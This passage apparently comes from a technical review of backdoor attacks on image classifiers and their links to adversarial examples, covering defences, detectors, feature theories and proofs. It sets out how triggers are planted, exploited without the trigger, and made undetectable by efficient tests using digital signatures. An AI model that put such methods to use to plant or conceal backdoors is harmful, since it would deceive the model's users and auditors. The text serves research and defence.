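If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender can use them in place of the unknown trigger. Mu and colleagues make untargeted adversarial examples against the backdoored model and fine-tune the model on them with their correct labels. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. They then fine-tune the model on ordinary images to recover accuracy.

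Most repair methods need clean images, but this one can start with a random sample of the poisoned training data. After each round, it selects the images that the original and repaired models label similarly, because these are likely to be clean, and uses them in the next round. Mu and colleagues report that this removed five kinds of backdoor without an obvious loss of accuracy and worked better than earlier defences. The selection step probably matters, because two triggered images were enough to spoil GARD's repair.

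Adversarial training strengthened the backdoor in the experiments of Weng and colleagues but weakens it here because the training data differ. Weng and colleagues trained on triggered images with the target label throughout, so every pass over the data reinforced the response to the trigger. In the repair, the model has already learned the backdoor, and the adversarial examples that imitate it carry their correct labels. As long as few triggered images remain in the repair data, training does little to reinforce the old response.

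*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) uses adversarial examples that fool both the backdoored model and a second model under repair, and trains the second model until it no longer makes the same mistakes as the first. In one test with a BadNets backdoor, this reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 0.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 45.40% to 39.95%. Neural Attention Distillation, tested on the same backdoored model, left an ASR of 95.55%. Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR to 0.42% but reduced clean accuracy to 5.05%.

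A trigger can still do harm when its ASR is zero. After the repair in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, the model classified only 6.27% of triggered images correctly, a far lower rate than for clean images. The attacker could no longer choose the label but could still cause an error on most images, much as an untargeted adversarial patch would.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites two further observations from work on convolutional networks. An adversarial attack that starts from a triggered image tends to move it back to its original class, which makes sense if undoing the trigger is the easiest way to leave the target class. Adversarial examples computed against a repaired model can also reactivate the backdoor, in which case the repair has disabled the original trigger without fully removing the backdoor.

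Repairs may also work less well outside the original experiments. Abad and colleagues tested a selection of published defences on harder datasets and with less visible triggers, and often got much worse results than the original papers reported. They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

### Using someone else's backdoor

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), Sun and colleagues argued that people with access to a backdoored model can exploit the backdoor without knowing its trigger. The drift that Mu and colleagues measured supports this claim. Someone with the model's weights can run an untargeted attack, see which label comes up most often, and optimize a patch for that label.

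Searches for backdoor triggers have produced patches that make a classifier output the planted label without the original trigger. Neural Cleanse's patches and TrojAI's optimized sign patches both did this often, although InverTune's search sometimes converged on the wrong label.

An outside attacker can control many clean models too, so a backdoor matters here only to the extent that it makes this easier, which varies between models. In one of the poisoned models that Xu and colleagues tested, the target class needed a far smaller pattern than the other classes did. But in the CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues repaired, the smallest working patch was on average only about a quarter smaller in the poisoned models than in the clean ones, so the backdoor gave an outside attacker little advantage.

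### Detectors and bait

A model's owner can try to catch altered images as they arrive instead of repairing the model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, adapted four detectors of adversarial examples to look for triggered images. One detector makes many slightly altered copies of the model and flags an image if the share of copies that disagree with the original model's label is above a threshold. An ordinary adversarial example usually lies just across the decision boundary, so small changes to the model often change its label.

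Triggered images tend to lie farther from the boundary than adversarial examples, so Jin and colleagues had to change the detection methods. They report that the revised detectors caught triggered images more accurately than the originals caught adversarial examples. The greater distance comes from using one pattern for every image. A trigger must be strong enough for the hardest images, so it pushes the others well past the boundary. The universal pattern in the invented classifier does this too, moving one image's score from 0.5 to −2. Jin and colleagues mainly compared triggers with perturbations made for single images, so their result doesn't show that distance can distinguish a trigger from a universal perturbation.

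Shan, Willson and colleagues had already used the link between the two attacks as a defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019). They planted backdoors, which they called trapdoors, in their own models. An attacker searching for an adversarial example is likely to land on one of these trapdoors, and the resulting image then produces activations inside the network that resemble the trapdoor's. The model's owner knows the trapdoors and can flag such images. The defence relies on the same drift towards a backdoor that Mu and colleagues later described. Other researchers later broke it. An attacker who knows about the trapdoors has reason to avoid them and can still exploit the model's ordinary weaknesses.

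### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also create something like a backdoor by accident. PGD is slow because it needs several gradient computations for each training image, so fast adversarial training uses a single FGSM step instead, often from a random starting point. Sometimes the model suddenly becomes very good at resisting FGSM but loses its resistance to other attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

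Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting with a backdoor. The table gives results, in per cent, for a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 16 brightness levels. The first row is the network at the point in training when it best resisted PGD, and the other rows are finished networks.

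| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast training, best point | 54.69 | 34.31 | 26.01 |
| Fast training, finished | 80.80 | 76.62 | 0.00 |
| With a penalty on class patterns | 73.34 | 44.15 | 33.99 |
| With a penalty on unusual weights | 74.84 | 46.81 | 36.21 |
| NuAT, an earlier method | 75.29 | 45.31 | 34.85 |

Zero accuracy under PGD is not evidence of a backdoor, since Weng and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network also scored 0%. The 76.62% accuracy under FGSM is surprising because FGSM perturbations should make an image harder to classify. After the collapse, the network classified training images with these perturbations at least as accurately as unaltered ones.

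Calculating the perturbation requires the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the network learns to use this information through a separate internal pathway, much as a backdoored network responds to a trigger. They call this trigger overfitting. The network produces the perturbations during training, so no attacker needs to supply a pattern.

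They think catastrophic overfitting most closely resembles what happens with unlearnable data, where someone adds a faint pattern to every training image and keeps the labels correct. A network trained on such images learns the patterns and performs badly on clean images. They consider catastrophic overfitting a weaker form of this because the network still classifies most clean images correctly.

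To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss to discourage patterns shared within a class. This prevented the collapse, which they take as confirmation that such patterns exist. But NuAT and other methods also prevent the collapse without targeting class patterns, so this is weaker evidence than they suggest. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. If each class had its own strong trigger, the FGSM perturbations should be more alike. They say the shared patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations.

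Treatments that work on both problems give better support. Fine-tuning the whole collapsed network on clean images, a common way to remove backdoors, restored its accuracy under PGD to about 34%, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. They also noticed that collapsed networks had some unusually large weights. Penalizing these weights prevented the collapse and also helped with unlearnable data. With patterns of up to 4 brightness levels, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%, about as high as adversarial training and in less than half the time. At 8 levels, it reached only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training. They suggest that networks can easily link stronger patterns to a label without unusual weights.

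The FGSM perturbation resembles an ordinary backdoor trigger less closely. A backdoor trigger is a chosen pattern that produces a wrong label, and an attacker can add it to new images without knowing their classes. The FGSM perturbation leads to the correct label, so an attacker gains nothing by adding it to an image. Computing it also requires the network's gradients and the correct label.

The effect would be more like a backdoor if a fixed pattern could be separated from the perturbations and reused. One could test this by adding the average perturbation for dogs to pictures of cats and counting how often the collapsed network classifies them as dogs. The same pattern would also have to fail on a network trained without the collapse, since otherwise it might be an ordinary universal perturbation. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting such patterns to future work.

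## Measurements inside the network: do both attacks use the same features?

In the collapsed networks that Zhao and colleagues studied, faint perturbations carried information about the correct label, and the networks learned to use it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that natural images also carry such information, in non-robust features that people can't see. In their account, networks learn these features because they improve accuracy, and adversarial attacks exploit them. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a backdoor trigger is a non-robust feature that somebody added to the data. If so, the two attacks would rely on the same mechanism in the network and differ only in where the feature came from.

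### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if this still holds, for some positive γ, after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

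E [ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. In the invented classifier, suppose images of class A score 2 on average and images of class B score −2. The score is then a useful feature, because the average of y · f is 2. But changing each pixel by 0.025 can move any image's score by 2.5 toward the other class, which lowers that average to −0.5.

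Poisoning adds another feature to this data, namely whether the corner pixel is above half brightness. Every image with a corner pixel that bright is labeled B. A change of 0.025 can't move the pixel across that threshold, so this feature is robust under the same budget. By the strict definition, a faint trigger can be a non-robust feature, but a visible one usually isn't.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

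To test whether networks learn from non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and used it to alter its own training images. For each image they picked a class t, computed a targeted adversarial example within a small limit on the size of the change, and stored it with the label t, so a picture that people see as a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They picked t at random in one version and based it on the original class in the other, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images, in per cent.

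| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, t picked at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, t fixed for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stronger evidence, because a classifier that had learned from ears and fur would call real dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The classifier in that row scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also occur in unaltered photographs.

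A poisoner follows nearly the same procedure of adding a pattern, changing the label and training. But a network learns nothing about clean images from a BadNets trigger, because the trigger doesn't appear in them. This may be one difference between backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations, unless the poisoner uses a universal perturbation as the trigger.

Ilyas and colleagues also used their result to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if they and the ResNet-50 pick up similar non-robust features.

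### Objections to the non-robust feature account

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations may add a trace of visible features from class t. He showed that this leakage can give a classifier a small amount of test accuracy when t is random. Leakage doesn't explain the fixed version well, because the visible features there point to the wrong label.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a broader objection by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the other kind of vulnerability "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one model's weights. A pattern that exploits one of these bugs would fail on other models, as a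 planted trigger would.

Other critics question how strange or how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a network can't learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as natural ones. That would limit the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, but the accuracies they measured would still be valid.

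### Universal perturbations as features

Those experiments used perturbations made for single images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared these with universal perturbations. They recorded a network's scores for all the classes when the input was the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the sum of the two. They calculated the correlation between each of the first two sets of scores and the third. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

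To check the measure, they added together pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation with the sum in 96% of those cases. As expected, the scores of an image with moderate random noise still correlated strongly with those of the original image, at 0.91.

A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" reversed the roles. The scores for the sum followed those of the perturbation, and their correlation with the image's own scores was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the features and the image acts as noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, though less strongly. A PGD perturbation for a single image did not. The image's scores still correlated more with the sum, even though the label had changed,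 so the perturbation seems to form features only in combination with its own image. (The main comparisons all use one photograph on one network, VGG-19, with further examples in a supplement.)

If images act only as background noise to a universal perturbation, an attacker should be able to compute one from unrelated photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three datasets other than ImageNet, including one of places. Averaged over eight target classes, the resulting perturbations made GoogLeNet assign the target label to between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 59.9% for perturbations computed from ImageNet's own training images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as background.

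The perturbations contain shapes that look a little like sea lions, but the features were largely specific to one network or family, even though all five networks tested had learned from ImageNet. A pattern computed on VGG-16 made that network label 82.9% of images "sea lion". The rate was 13.7% on the closely related VGG-19 and at most 0.03% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, although the pattern still changed 37% to 54% of those three networks' labels.

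Someone who tested the VGG-16 pattern on a clean ResNet-152 would therefore find almost no response for the target class and could mistake the pattern for a planted trigger. Huang and colleagues did get targeted patterns to transfer between CLIP encoders, but only by optimizing them against many encoders at once.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a backdoor trigger. It would probably dominate the image too, since it has to produce the same label whatever the picture shows.

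### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores what it has learned, rather than in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues do. A layer with n neurons describes an image with n numbers, which form a point in n-dimensional space, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but if most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

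The cost is interference. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ, it also adds a little to every feature j whose direction overlaps with its own:

aᵢ ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

The angle brackets denote the overlap between two directions, which is zero when they are at right angles. Networks can learn to ignore these small false signals, but an attacker can make many of them add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "toaster" by 0.05. Activating each feature by 0.1 raises "toaster" by only 0.005, but activating all 100 raises it by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of sum for pixels rather than for features inside the network.

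*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks become more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they pack in more features per dimension, but its conclusions about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice were tentative. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them, varying how often the features were present in the data. Rarer features led to more superposition and generally to more vulnerability, although vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and, in the networks they compared, roughly halved the average interference between features.

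In real networks nobody knows the full list of features, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They took versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training and trained sparse autoencoders on them, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders did better on the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change the superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they have no evidence from a real network that superposition causes the vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same toy model to explain the effect of adversarial training.

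The relabelling experiment doesn't settle the dispute. According to Gorton and Lewis, an attack activates interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, and a new network can learn from these combinations. Both accounts can also be partly right, since a network could store non-robust features in superposition.

Superposition suggests that training on a backdoor trigger could give the trigger its own direction in activation space, while an adversarial pattern might reach the same label by slightly changing many unrelated features. Researchers could look for this difference, but none of the main experiments by Gorton and Lewis used backdoored networks.

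### One direction for the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for such a direction in backdoored vision transformers. A vision transformer turns each tile of the image into a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the others and determines the label. The models they studied had 12 blocks, each adding its output to the tokens.

To find the direction, the researchers took clean images x and the same images with the trigger, xₜ. They recorded the activations in each block l and averaged the differences over N pairs:

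rˡ = (1/N) Σ ( xₜˡ − xˡ )

Averaging across images cancels effects that vary between them, leaving what the trigger adds consistently. One direction was calculated for the class token and another for all tokens together.

They first tested it by steering. They added rˡ to the activations while the model processed clean images and counted how often the label changed to the target class. They also subtracted rˡ while the model processed triggered images and counted how often the original label came back. The summary figures come from the block where the combined effect increased most from the previous block.

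The second test removed the direction from the weights. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens becomes:

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

This removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along r̂, the trigger's direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the original output were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), the new output would be (0, 4).

The models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection. The summary covers the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%. Figures are percentages, and the steering results are for all tokens.

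| Dataset (models) | ASR before | Clean images sent to target by adding r | Triggered images restored by subtracting r | ASR after removal | Clean accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 97.6 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 0.3 | 95.4, 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 96.9 | 87.5 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 78.6, 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (8) | 99.0 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 1.3 | 70.7, 70.4 |
| All (33) | 97.7 | 93.7 | 53.8 | 6.7 | 82.8, 82.0 |

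Steering the class token alone worked less well. It sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class and restored 21.3% of triggered ones. Removal worked on every attack except the blended cartoon on CIFAR-100, where one model's ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. After removal, the models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly on average. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between this figure and clean accuracy to the trigger itself, which distorts the image.

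Recall figures in an appendix suggest that, in some models, the trigger direction overlaps heavily with what the model normally uses to recognize the target class. Judging by the numbers, the figures are for the target class and give the share of its clean images that the model still recognizes. In a CIFAR-100 model with an optimized patch trigger and 5% poisoning, recall fell from 90% to zero. With a faint trigger that varies from image to image, it fell from 89% to 74%. Losing an entire class out of 100 lowers average accuracy by only about one point, so a small loss of clean accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is nearly separate from the rest of the model.

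The direction also differed by trigger. For patches and the blended cartoon, adding the all-token direction worked from the earliest blocks, because each part of a fixed trigger always falls on the same tiles. Fainter triggers reached the class token in earlier blocks than visible ones, presumably because the model can detect them in every tile separately. Triggers of the same kind usually behaved similarly across datasets.

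These tests show that the direction controls the backdoor, but not that only backdoors have such a direction. Karayalçin and colleagues did not repeat the procedure with a targeted universal perturbation on a clean transformer, and Zhang and colleagues' results make it plausible that such a pattern would also shift the activations consistently. A useful test would be to remove that direction too and check whether clean accuracy falls more than it does when the backdoor direction is removed, especially in the target class.

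### Whether PGD switches the trigger direction on

Mu and colleagues found that adversarial examples for backdoored classifiers tend to be classified as the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues knew the trigger direction, so they could check whether such examples also activate the trigger's representation. They ran five steps of PGD on clean images, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, and compared the resulting change in the class token with the trigger direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

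The table covers CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning. The shares are the paper's counts divided by 3,200, the total number of images. An even spread over the 99 wrong classes would give each about 1%. Each similarity column gives two averages, first for examples that received the target label, then for all others.

| Trigger | Share given target label | Similarity, layer 6 | Similarity, layer 11 |
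|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced colour levels (BPP) | 31.2% | 0.77, 0.32 | 0.87, 0.16 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 1.9% | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.73, −0.05 |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 5.5% | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.27, 0.02 |
| Optimized patch (TrojanNN) | 0.8% | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.33, 0.00 |
| Blended cartoon | 0.2% | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.46, 0.00 |

With the two faint triggers, adversarial examples that reached the target class activated the trigger direction by the middle of the network. With the visible triggers, they activated it little or not at all until the last layers, where some similarity is likely anyway because both kinds of image end up in the same class. This fits the definition of a non-robust feature, since a PGD attack limited to 8 levels can reproduce a slight colour change but not a cartoon.

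Sharing a target class is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it first appears. On CIFAR-10, with the same poisoning rate, the BadNets model assigned its target label to 14.8% of PGD examples, somewhat above the 11% that an even spread would give. These examples had an average similarity of −0.03 to the trigger direction in layer 6, so they reached the target class through some other mechanism.

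The kind of trigger doesn't fully determine the outcome either. With SSBA, the faint trigger that varies from image to image, PGD almost never reached the target class on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached the target class for 3.8% of examples at 5% poisoning and 69.5% at 10%. At 10% poisoning, the average similarity in layer 6 was 0.81.

Karayalçin and colleagues ran 15 steps of PGD on triggered images to push them out of the target class. In six of the seven CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, between 21% and 32% of the images returned to their original class. (For the optimized patch, the paper gives 45.9% in one place and counts that imply 6% in another.) Among images that returned to their original class, the change in the last layers pointed strongly against the trigger direction, with an average similarity of −0.77 or lower for BadNets, BPP and the blended cartoon. Images that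 ended up in a different wrong class mostly showed the same reversal.

PGD switched the trigger direction off for both visible and faint triggers, but switched it on mainly for faint ones. An attack on a clean image can cause a misclassification in many ways, so it doesn't particularly need the backdoor. An attack on a triggered image has to counteract whatever makes the network assign it to the target class. It can do this by cancelling the patch's effect in later layers, without erasing the patch from the image.

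### What the method needs to know

Researchers need the trigger to calculate the direction, because the calculation uses pairs of images with and without it. Karayalçin and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the trigger and the poisoned data, and present the method as a research tool rather than a defence. An investigator could instead use a pattern found by trigger inversion, but a natural trigger might also yield a working direction.

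Another detector, which takes about a minute per model, needs neither the trigger nor any images. It checks whether the weights in the first few layers already favour one class unusually strongly, as they might if a backdoor had created a shortcut. It easily found the warping and colour-level backdoors, gave borderline results for SSBA, and failed on patch triggers. An attacker who controls training could probably avoid it.

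### Letting people look for the trigger

A less mathematical way to examine a model is to generate images that strongly activate a class and ask people what they see. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether this method reveals planted triggers. They implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

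| Type of trigger | Examples | Poisoned images per trojan | Trojan success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face, green star | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style of the whole image | Jaguar fur, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

They then applied nine tools that create images to produce a chosen response in the network. These included the adversarial patch method of Brown and colleagues, the trigger inversion detector TABOR, and methods that visualize what activates an inner neuron or the output for the target class. For each trojan, each tool made 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective.

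The study had 1,000 participants: 100 for each of the nine tools, and 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, they had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. Showing the output of all nine tools worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool helped people reliably recognize the style triggers, even though those trojans worked very well. TABOR was among the least effective tools, and visualizing inner neurons helped less than visualizing the target class's output.

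Two of the best tools make adversarial patches with an image generator, so that the patches look more like real objects. A third, SNAFUE, searches for natural pictures that the network processes much as it processes these patches. All three come from research on adversarial attacks. Even so, their images often didn't look enough like the trigger for a person to name it. The test also gave people eight options to choose from, which a real investigator wouldn't have.

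Casper and colleagues caution that 12 trojans and one survey format are a narrow test, and that planted triggers may be easier to find than ordinary faults because the network links them so strongly to one class. The survey also had no images made from a clean network, so it doesn't show whether people could tell a trigger from a natural weakness. One of the trojans, which taught the network to label pictures containing forks as cicadas, shows why this can be hard. Casper and colleagues compare it to the way any ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food. An investigator who saw a fork in the images generated for "cicada" would have good reason to be suspicious, but if the attacker had chosen a kind of food as the target, the fork would look like something the network had learned from honest data.

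## Mathematical results on telling a backdoor from a natural weakness

A better tool might distinguish a planted link between forks and food from a naturally learned one, or there might be no difference for any tool to detect. A proof can settle this where its assumptions hold, but failed detectors can't, because someone may always build a better one.

### A trigger as one more feature of the data

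*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) considers a defender who has the training set and wants to find the poisoned images in it. Many defences treat these images as outliers. Statisticians have good methods for removing outliers, but these require knowing something about the clean data, for example that it roughly follows a normal distribution, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

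Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. They support this with examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended towards predicting "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In another, they left the data unchanged and noted that an attacker can get an ordinary ImageNet model to predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture.

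The same set of cat pictures could come from an attacker who uses hats as a trigger or from a photographer who happened to photograph cats in hats, and no method that receives only the pictures could tell which. Every defence therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a hat can be large. Spectral signatures and similar defences assume that poisoned images produce unusual activations, but an attacker who knows this can avoid producing them.

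Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears. Let g(k) be the average score that models give to the training label of images with the feature, when k other images in the training set also have it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

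s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training set helps a model much more than adding one photograph with grass in it. A working trigger must be strong for some number k of training images containing it, because the score is low when no training image contains the trigger and high when all the poisoned images are included. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

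To measure the strength of a feature, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 set and estimated how much each training image affected the score of every other image. They proved that if these estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin, the poisoned images are the group whose members raise one another's scores the most. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search and usually removed the 10% of images it selected most often.

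They tested this on eight poisoned datasets. Models trained without the defence classified between 10.67% and 75.58% of triggered images correctly. After the removal, the figure was between 83.13% and 85.06%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence did slightly better on six of the datasets but reached only 71.27% on another.

The assumption failed at first on one dataset with 5% poisoning. Half of that dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding one more changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem. The trigger was strong for some values of k, as the argument requires, but the first experiment had measured its strength at other values.

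The method ranks images and removes the highest-ranked ones whether or not anyone poisoned the data. On a clean dataset, it would presumably remove images with a strong natural feature, so it can protect a model without showing that there was an attack.

### Spare capacity

In the invented two-class classifier, the attacker used a corner pixel that was black in every real image. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this into a general condition in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They assume that some classifier h* in the available class H labels everything correctly, and that training picks a classifier from H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker may use any trigger from a permitted set, as long as it doesn't change the true label of real images.

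Their measure, memorization capacity, is the largest number k for which one can find k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, with the following property. For every way of assigning a label bᵢ to each set, H contains a classifier ĥ that satisfies:

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ

Pr[ ĥ(x) = h*(x) ] = 1 for x drawn from the real data

The second line means the extra behaviour never affects accuracy on real data. To apply the measure to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that an attacker can produce by adding a permitted trigger to images outside the target class. They proved that a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least 1 and that none exists if it is 0. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once. The number of poisoned images needed doesn't grow with the number of clean ones, so poisoned images can be a tiny share of a large dataset. *A Geometric Approach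 to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates these theorems, describes the idea as "learning two classifiers in one".

For linear classifiers with d inputs and real data that varies in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. The invented classifier has 10,001 pixels, counting the corner, and its real images vary in at most 10,000 dimensions, so it has room for at least one trigger. Another pixel that is always black would make room for a second. Manoj and Blum also show that the capacity can be 0. This happens when the data reaches every part of a solid region and the classifier is a flat boundary through a fixed point inside it, because any shift in the boundary then mislabels some real inputs.

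Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but it isn't evidence of one. Clean data doesn't determine how the model labels inputs in X₁ to Xₖ, so training without an attacker could also produce wrong labels there, as it did when the corner weight started at −5 by chance. Manoj and Blum do not analyse such accidents, but they suggest studying whether memorization capacity also helps explain ordinary adversarial vulnerability.

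They also proved that, under certain conditions, removing poisoned images and training a robust classifier are nearly the same problem. The learner must know the set of permitted triggers and be able to train against all of them at once. Someone who can remove enough of the poison while keeping nearly all the clean images can then train a classifier that resists every permitted trigger. Conversely, someone with a training method that produces such a classifier despite the poison can use it to clean the data. Intuitively, a robust classifier's predictions will differ from the false labels, which shows which images to remove. The first proof holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned. The second holds for up to a sixth, and requires a training method that can tolerate twice the actual share of poisoned data.

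Under similar conditions, adversarial training can reveal that the training data is poisoned. A classifier can't both resist the trigger and fit many triggered images with false labels, so the training loss stays high. In a test on MNIST, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images. The theorem doesn't cover the backdoors in Weng and colleagues' experiments, which adversarial training strengthened, because the poisoned images had correct labels and the triggers were outside the perturbation budget used in training.

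### Models that pass every efficient test

Someone who buys a finished model may have no training data to inspect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

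Let h be an honestly trained classifier with labels +1 and −1, and h̃ the company's version. With the key, the company can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, this difference is negligible:

| Pr[ T(h̃) = 1 ] − Pr[ T(h) = 1 ] |

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which sets the length of the key. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n. If the difference is negligible, an efficient tester can in practice do hardly better than guess.

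In the black-box version, the tester can submit inputs and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, which is infeasible by assumption.

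This limits the clean-model comparison in *BackWeak*, where Wang and Zhao already had the trigger. A tester without a triggered image could query the tampered model and the original for years and get the same answers from both. Unlike a patch, the backdoor can't be copied. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help an outsider alter a new one, because each needs its own signature. But someone who inspects the model's internals may find the part that checks signatures, much as a user could notice the extra branch in an architectural backdoor.

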